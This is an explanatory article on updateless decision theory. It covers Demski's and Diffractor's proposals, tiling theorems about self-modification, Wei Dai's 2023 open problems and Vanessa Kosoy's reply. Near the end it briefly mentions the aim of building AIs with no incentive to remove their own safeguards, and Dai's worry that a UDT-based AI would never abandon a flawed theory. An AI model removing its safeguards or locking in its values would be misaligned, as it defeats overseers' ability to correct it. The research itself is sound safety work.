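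Demski also argued that people don't know exactly what their own prior is. If they built an AI to reason from it, they would want the AI to find out which candidate was correct and drop the others. A commenter replied that ordinary UDT can already plan to find out and act on the answer. Demski's response used an agent that is equally unsure whether it values puppies or rainbows and will later see evidence that settles the matter. Filling a universe with rainbows is worth 100 if it values rainbows, and filling one with puppies is worth 90 if it values puppies. The expected values by its prior are:

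| Policy | It cares only about the world it is in | It cares about both possible worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Make what the evidence favours | 95 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |

In the first column, the agent learns what it values and acts on it, as the commenter said. In the second, it makes rainbows even after discovering that it values puppies, because rainbows take fewer resources to make and its prior still gives weight to the world in which it values rainbows. Demski thinks a broad prior will include hypotheses of this kind and that they are hard to exclude in advance.

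He therefore considered a rule called Eventual Learning. At time t the agent applies UDT using the beliefs it would have had at some earlier time f(t), where f(t) may lag far behind t but grows without limit. Such an agent pays Omega for a while and eventually stops. Demski was not sure that rationality requires this. Soto objected that nobody can tell in general which updates are safe, so the agent still loses whatever it would have gained by not updating. Demski accepted that each decision involves this choice, but said an agent facing many of them can pay in some and refuse in others.

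Bargaining between the possible worlds might determine how often to pay. Suppose you start with $500, Omega will come five times, and you maximise the product of your final balances in the two worlds. Paying twice leaves $300 in one and $20,500 in the other, a product of 6.15 million. Paying three times gives $200 × $30,500, or 6.10 million, and paying all five times gives zero. So you pay twice, whereas an agent that maximises their sum pays every time.

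This calculation assumes that both worlds end up with nothing if they fail to agree. But the world that pays would keep its $500 by refusing, so it has no reason to bargain. Demski noticed this and imagined the payments as part of a larger deal. He also wondered whether an agent should use products, which correspond to geometric averages, for some kinds of uncertainty and sums for others. LessWrong's topic page *Open-Minded Updatelessness* lists another of his posts, *Geometric UDT*, from November 2025.

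### Allowing fewer worlds

Diffractor, who had tried to help Demski and Soto find an algorithm, thought that research had stalled because researchers were allowing for every possible environment. For any policy, some environment rewards exactly that policy and punishes all others, so no agent can learn to do well everywhere. This difficulty doesn't appear in standard decision problems because they give the agent a complete description of its environment as its prior, without explaining how the agent could have acquired it.

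Diffractor's alternative, UDT1.01, starts with environments in which the effects of small changes in behaviour simply add up. With two actions, two possible observations and ten steps, describing such an environment takes about two million numbers. Without the restriction, the count would be more than 300 digits long. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, the fourth part of Diffractor's series, reduces the two million to about two thousand by having the agent track only how an action changes its own expected utility, rather than everything the action influences.

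The same part proposes a rule for which beliefs an agent should use. The agent judges an action's effects on the future by its current beliefs, and the effects on other possible worlds by the beliefs it held just before it learned which world was real. In the pi game, those are its beliefs just before it computed the digit, when it knew much more than it did at the start of its life. The agent may break such an implied promise if far more turns out to be at stake than its earlier self expected.

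Diffractor also argued that, under certain assumptions, logical inductors come to believe they should think longer before deciding. One of these assumptions fails when an opponent can see the commitments you make now but can't predict what you would decide later, which is exactly when a commitment race is tempting.

According to its series page, *UDT1.01* was planned as ten posts, with an algorithm in the eighth. The first five had appeared by the end of April 2024, but the one with the algorithm is missing. The fifth is about logical inductors, and Diffractor wrote in the fourth that its results were not quite enough to combine them with UDT1.01.

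### The tiling theorems

Designing an agent's way of deciding is wasted effort if the agent would rather replace it. A tiling theorem is a proof that, under stated assumptions, an agent does not want to modify itself. Earlier work on tiling studied agents that must prove their actions are good, but Löb's theorem, a result in logic, was an obstacle. Demski and colleagues avoided it by using agents that reason with probabilities. They knew of no earlier tiling theorem for UDT, and they describe their own proofs as sketches.

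Their theorem for UDT1.1 needs one assumption, Policy Fairness, which means that a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. Suppose one robot rewires itself with a soldering iron so that it will act differently tomorrow, while another only pretends to solder and tomorrow chooses to act as the first one does. Under Policy Fairness, the two do equally well. Every self-modifying policy therefore has an equally good counterpart that modifies nothing, so a UDT1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

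The proof is short because a UDT1.1 agent chooses all its actions at once and never has to trust a later self. Real agents do have to trust their later selves, since they can't predict everything they will later work out. Demski and colleagues therefore wanted a theorem for UDT1 as well.

In their first attempt, Demski and colleagues assume that if another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent will also judge each of that policy's actions to be at least as good. This rules out cases like the red and green buttons. They call the assumption bold and unjustifiable, because it amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

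A further theorem makes the agent reason about its later choice. It covers only modifications that force a single action in one other situation. Suppose that modification m would force the later action b. The argument runs as follows:

1. Doing m is worth the same as pretending to do m and later choosing b freely. This is a more detailed fairness assumption.
2. That pair of actions is worth no more than the best available pair.
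3. The agent expects to do at least as well if it takes a suitable action now and its later action is "whichever one belongs to the best pair", even though it hasn't worked out which one that is. This is Faith in Joint Argmax.
4. The agent is certain that UDT1 would pick that same later action, and that it will follow UDT1. So it expects to do at least as well by leaving its later self alone as by doing m.

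Faith in Joint Argmax is a strong assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The agent needn't predict its later action, but its estimate of how well that action will turn out must be at least as high as if it could. They admit the assumption nearly defeats the purpose of the theorem. The proof also requires probabilities about the agent's own probabilities, and a computer could not carry out the known way of handling those without contradiction.

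Policy Fairness is also open to doubt. In the comments on Demski's 2024 post, one reader compared a person who programs an AI to take some action with the same AI choosing that action a thousand years later. The person's decision is probably evidence of what other humans decide, and the AI's decision is probably evidence of what other advanced AIs decide. If so, the two decisions can have different consequences even though the resulting action is the same. Demski replied that a tiling theorem has to exclude such cases by assumption, and the reader thought this was a lot to assume.

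None of these theorems solves the problem of the arbitrary early prior. Demski and colleagues use another variant of counterfactual mugging to explain what a solution should do. Omega now asks for $10 on heads and offers $100 on tails. The coin's bias is unknown, with every degree of bias equally likely, and Omega shows you some practice tosses first.

Suppose Omega bases its prediction on what you would do after seeing those same tosses. If h is the probability of heads given those tosses, paying costs $10h on average and brings in $100(1 − h), so you should pay if h is below 10/11. Nine heads out of nine practice tosses put h at exactly 10/11, and a tenth head makes refusing better. If Omega instead pays out with a probability equal to your overall chance of paying, averaged over all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should pay whatever tosses you saw. For any given set of tosses,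 paying costs at most $10 and brings in $50 on average, because the coin lands tails half the time across all possible biases.

A UDT1.1 agent thus learns from the practice tosses exactly when Omega's prediction takes them into account. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat its own calculations the same way, so that a poor early prior does little harm when nobody's prediction depends on it. It is unclear what would count as an observation in that case. They suggest using the agent's entire set of beliefs, but a statement listing all of a logical inductor's current probabilities is longer than any statement it has yet assigned a probability.

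Sam Eisenstat devised a modified logical inductor that gets around this problem of size. The agent also needs sensible beliefs about what would follow from each way it might respond to such a huge observation. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few more consistency conditions would provide these beliefs. Demski and Soto had earlier tried adding conditions of this kind, and they got a version of UDT, but it was not a very good one and did not lead to a tiling theorem.

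## Which problems did Wei Dai still see in 2023, and what has been said in reply?

In September 2023 Dai published *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* on LessWrong. He thought that MIRI had perhaps made a mistake by presenting FDT as a clear advance, and that academic philosophers might have taken more interest if MIRI had argued that this line of thought makes decision theory look harder. In his view, the field used to have one major open problem, the choice between CDT and EDT in cases like Newcomb's, and now it had "a whole bunch more". He was unsure "whether UDT is even on the right track".

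He took back part of this in the comments. MIRI had sent him drafts of its papers, and he didn't think he had objected to how they presented the theory. UDT had looked like a clear advance in its early days because it seemed to solve several problems at once, and nobody knew the remaining ones would stay open for so long.

By 2023 Dai had mostly stopped working on decision theory and turned to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how philosophical reasoning works. He listed seven problems that he had been trying to solve, or hoping others would solve:

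1. Indexical values, which are preferences that refer to oneself, are not reflectively consistent. UDT leaves no room for them, but people seem to have them.
2. Commitment races also arise over calculations, and it is unclear how an agent could be updateless about logic.
3. UDT turns different approaches to anthropic reasoning into different preferences, which may only sidestep the problem.
4. A few CDT agents in a population of UDT agents do better than the UDT agents.
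5. Game theory is more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents.
6. A UDT agent knows its own source code, and humans don't know theirs.
7. Nobody has shown how to define logical counterfactuals so that they lead to reasonable decisions.

As far as Dai knew, nobody had a definitive solution to any of these problems. Soto replied that he and Demski had already run into commitment races and logical counterfactuals in their own work on UDT.

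### Caring about oneself

Two selfish people can agree on every fact about the world and still disagree about which outcome is better, because each wants the good things for themselves. The utility function in UDT can't express this kind of preference, because it assigns numbers to complete histories, and nothing in a history is marked "me". A UDT agent can value one copy of itself more than another, but how much it values each copy can't change with what it observes.

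The comments on Dai's earlier post about selfishness, *Where do selfish values come from?*, contain a simple example. You care only about your own pleasure, and a machine is about to copy you. One copy will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, you could turn out to be either copy, so you want the chooser to be generous, because you expect 1 unit if it is and 0.5 units if it is selfish. But after the copying, the chooser gets 1 unit by being selfish and nothing by being generous, so it is selfish. You would therefore rewrite your values before the copying if you could.

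The post describes three ways to build a selfish agent. It could value only what it perceives. It could have a fixed utility function containing a detailed description of itself. Or it could start by caring about everyone and, after each observation, stop caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing. Only the agent with the fixed utility function is reflectively consistent, but humans aren't born with such a description of themselves.

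An AI of the third design would freeze its current values. Dai thought a person might instead decide that it had been a mistake to let observations change their values, and return to their earlier ones. Someone who returned to the values they had before their first observation would no longer be selfish. He didn't know which of these a person should do.

Indexical values also explain why many people refuse to take Left in the Bomb case. Suppose you see the bomb and know that you may be the predictor's simulation. If you are, you will vanish whatever you choose. If you are real, taking Left will burn you to death, so a selfish person takes Right. A commenter objected that this person would have wanted to commit to Left before looking. Dai accepted that, but the person could answer that they made no such commitment, and he had no reply to this unless someone could show that indexical values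 are wrong.

One reader of the 2023 post suggested that an agent unsure whether it is the original or a copy should serve the original's interests. A simulated agent would then pay Omega for the sake of the real one. The suggestion helps only if Omega predicts by simulation. Another reader doubted that there is always a fact about which instance is the original.

### Probability or preference

The standard puzzle about anthropic reasoning is Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads, and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads?

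"Halfers" answer 1/2 because Beauty always knew she would wake, so she learns nothing by waking. *Anthropic decision theory*, by the philosopher Stuart Armstrong, traces this answer to the "self-sampling assumption". "Thirders" answer 1/3 because, over many repetitions, one waking in three follows heads.

A UDT agent doesn't have to settle this. Suppose that at each waking Beauty can buy a ticket for $x that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. She needs only a policy, and the best policy depends on how she adds up her winnings:

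| What Beauty cares about | Result on heads | Result on tails | Highest price she should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total winnings | −x | 2 × (1 − x) | 2/3 of a dollar |
| Average winnings per waking | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 of a dollar |

The two prices equal the probabilities that thirders and halfers assign to tails, so their dispute about probability becomes one about what Beauty wants.

Dai knew of no good reason to think this wrong, but he doubted that it solves anything. Someone still has to say which preferences are right, or show that none are. He had once written that UDT converts anthropic problems into ethical ones, and he remarked that people haven't been very good at solving ethical problems.

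An earlier exchange with Armstrong shows how hard it is to say what a selfish person should prefer. In one variant, if a coin lands heads, one Beauty is created in Room 1, and if it lands tails, one is created in each of Rooms 1 and 2. Whoever is in Room 1 can buy a ticket that pays $1 on heads. Before she learns her room, a selfish Beauty would agree to pay up to two-thirds of a dollar, because on tails she has an even chance of being in Room 2 and paying nothing. Once she learns she is in Room 1, Armstrong's method has her pay only up to half a dollar. He explained that learning her room changes her preferences as well as her information, since she no longer cares about anyone in Room 2.

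Dai replied with a more ordinary case. Experimenters toss a coin, tell 99 people how it landed and tell one person the opposite. You hear "heads". By common sense, a ticket paying $1 on heads is worth up to $0.99 to you. But if you average only over the people you might be (those who heard "heads"), buying the ticket at price x yields 1 − x on heads and −x on tails, so you should pay no more than $0.50. Armstrong answered that averaging over all 100 people gives $0.99. UDT has no rule for choosing which group to average over, and Dai pointed out that Armstrong had used the narrower one for the Beauty in Room 1.

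### A few CDT agents among many UDT agents

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect without talking. Suppose each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player scores 5 and the other 0. The players come from a population of 99% UDT agents and 1% CDT agents, and are paired at random to play once. Everyone knows the percentages, but nobody can tell which theory their opponent uses.

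CDT agents defect because defecting scores more whatever the other player does. UDT agents reason that all UDT agents will choose alike, so they compare these averages:

| | If UDT agents cooperate | If UDT agents defect |
|---|---|---|
| UDT agent's average | 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 0 = 2.97 | 1 |
| CDT agent's average | 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.96 | 1 |

The UDT agents therefore cooperate, and with these payoffs they would do so whenever they made up more than a third of the population. Cooperating is the right choice by their own standards, but the CDT agents score far higher.

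This matters because one of the main arguments for UDT is that other agents would want to adopt it. A CDT agent who expects to meet Omega, for example, would like to become someone who pays. But in this population, switching to UDT would lower a CDT agent's payoff from 4.96 to about 2.97. A UDT agent doesn't want to switch either, because it reasons that the other UDT agents would do the same and everyone would get 1. Since neither kind of agent wants to switch, Dai asked on what basis UDT could be a clear advance.

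Some readers compared the CDT agents to cheats, who gain when others wrongly believe that everyone's choices are linked. Dai answered that the CDT agents don't deceive anyone, because everyone has correct beliefs about the population. Another reader blamed group size. If two groups each maximise their own average score, the smaller group does better by defecting against the larger one. But a lone UDT agent among CDT agents gets no such advantage. Dai also denied that UDT agents form a group in this sense, because a UDT agent would exploit another if it could do so without consequences for itself.

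A further reply was that any recognisable minority could do the same. If everyone uses UDT, but 99% are in blue rooms and 1% are in red rooms, perhaps those in red rooms could defect as safely as the CDT agents do. The commenter saw that this works only if the agents' prior already includes their room colour. Agents who learn it later would follow the policy they would have chosen beforehand. They would all cooperate, because that gives an average payoff of 3 across the population, compared with about 2.99 if only those in red rooms defect.

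The long run looks worse for UDT. If high scorers multiply faster, CDT agents will spread until UDT agents make up less than a third of the population. The UDT agents will then defect as well, and everyone will score 1. One commenter thought UDT agents who foresaw this would defect from the start. That follows if they care about their share of the population, but if they care only about their own scores, they gain by cooperating until their share falls below a third.

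The replies show that CDT agents do well here only because they are rare. A population of only UDT agents would average 3, compared with 1 for a population of only CDT agents. But this gives a CDT agent in the mixed population no reason to switch to UDT.

### Decisions without source code

A UDT agent can ask what follows from its choice because it knows its own program, but a human has no such program to inspect. Dai later wrote that this made him somewhat suspicious of treating an agent as an algorithm, though he saw no better way to make the question well defined.

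One reader replied that people reason about linked decisions all the time. They vote because democracy would fail if everyone like them stayed at home, and they don't litter because everyone else might do the same. They do reason this way, but the argument is only as good as their estimate of how strongly the decisions are linked, and the voting argument doesn't provide that estimate. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, if the other player will make the same choice as you with probability r, cooperating is worth 3r and defecting is worth r + 5 × (1 − r), so cooperating is better only if r is above 5/7, or about 0.71.

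Even agents that can read their own code may have trouble cooperating. Dai said the general hope was that UDT agents would cooperate despite differences in their code, since few agents will be exact copies. A commenter wasn't sure they would. If cooperation depends on the agents being alike, small differences might prevent it. Cooperation might be more robust if each agent could read the other's code, but people can't read their own code or each other's.

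Another researcher proposed asking what you should expect given that your brain goes through the process you call "deciding to do X". This requires no source code, but it is a form of evidential decision theory (EDT), and people have to estimate the link between that process and the outcome themselves.

### Kosoy's reply

Vanessa Kosoy objected to Dai's description of most of the problems as "wide open". She is one of the developers of infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of learning agents in which an agent's hypotheses may describe only part of the world and the agent plans for the worst case in the rest. She argued that all seven problems reduce to two tasks in this theory.

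One problem is the "monotonicity principle" in the version of the theory that covers physics and copies. Roughly, under this principle an agent can't count an extra experience as making things worse. If humans fit the theory, it seems to follow that experiences worse than death don't matter, and that only the best-off of your copies counts. Kosoy disliked this conclusion and hoped either to change the mathematics or to find that humans are a different sort of agent. Her answers on anthropic reasoning and source code depended on which of these worked out.

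She was more definite about indexical values. In her theory, an agent's copies value one another equally, and she thought it irrational not to commit to this in advance. She compared selfish copies to a person who keeps putting off a task, whose earlier and later selves disagree and should negotiate. This is good advice before the copying, but it doesn't address the case of a copy that already exists and never made that commitment.

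The other task was to complete an unpublished idea called "infra-Bayesian haggling". Each agent first demands the best result it could get, then gradually lowers its demand. When some group of agents can guarantee what its members demand, they fix their strategies, and the rest keep lowering their demands. In the prisoner's dilemma above, both players start by demanding 5. If they lower their demands at the same pace, they can settle on 3 each by cooperating. If one lowers its demand much faster, it may settle for the 1 it can guarantee by defecting, and the other then does best by defecting too.

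Kosoy first told Dai that these agents reach outcomes in which nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. She later wrote in the thread that some of her claims had been wrong, and apologised for sharing a half-baked idea. The result holds for two players only if they are similar enough, and it can fail for three or more even if they are identical.

For Dai's puzzle she used a version with three players, two of whom start out as updateless agents. Three identical hagglers all cooperate. If two lower their demands at the same speed and the third does so very slowly, the slow one defects while the other two cooperate. If all three lower their demands at very different speeds, everyone may defect. A CDT agent could therefore become a slow haggler and do no worse than before.

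This removes the CDT agent's reason not to convert, but only because the agent keeps defecting after it converts. Kosoy found that if everyone can choose how slowly to haggle, they are back in a game like Chicken, where haggling stubbornly is the equivalent of going straight.

She also argued that no decision theory could win every game. In Chicken, any sensible agent swerves against a rock that always goes straight. Two agents with the same ideal theory would have to share the risk or the loss equally, so the rock would do better against one of them than they would do against each other. Dai replied that a rock has no decision theory, whereas the CDT agent in his example has one and prefers to keep it.

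Kosoy thought that later work on learning agents had strengthened the intuition behind UDT and supported many of its recommendations, though she didn't defend any existing formal version of it. Dai found her treatment of the three-player game plausible if the mathematics worked out, but he was reluctant to let it make him much more confident in UDT. In his experience, an approach that seems close to solving a philosophical problem usually runs into new problems. He admitted that his scepticism had once "backfired spectacularly", when he paid little attention to Satoshi Nakamoto's messages about Bitcoin.

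They also disagreed about the prior, which affects how fast an agent haggles. Dai said he would be unsatisfied if the choice of prior turned out to be arbitrary. Kosoy thought the choice had to be subjective, because each prior does well in the universes to which it gives more weight and none does best in all of them.

### After 2023

A LessWrong user who later reviewed the post saw little in it at first. After working on particular problems, mostly about trade between agents that can't affect each other, the reviewer came to think its main claim was true and important, though perhaps not all its examples had aged well.

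In a later discussion Dai wrote that he no longer fully endorsed UDT. It still seemed better to him than any other specific theory he knew, but he wasn't confident that it would last. He was more strongly opposed to building it into AIs. Reflective consistency is what first made UDT attractive, but if UDT has it, an AI that starts with UDT will never choose to give it up, even if the theory is wrong.

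In November 2025 Dai published *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a list of problems he had tried to make clear to other people. It includes decision theory among the philosophical problems and UDT separately, among specific ideas that have problems. When a reader of the LessWrong version asked who outside MIRI's circle had made progress on any of them, Dai said that not many people came to mind. He mentioned work on decision theory by people around the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, but most of it came after he had moved on, and he couldn't say how much of it was progress.

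Wei Dai has remained focused on metaphilosophy. In Forethought's 2026 interview *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, he discussed whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AIs with crucial questions about the distant future.

MIRI moved away from decision theory too. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, and its agent foundations team, which had worked on these questions, left later that year. The research continued on a smaller scale, and in 2025 Demski and colleagues published their tiling theorems, hoping to learn how to build an AI that would have no incentive to remove its own safeguards.
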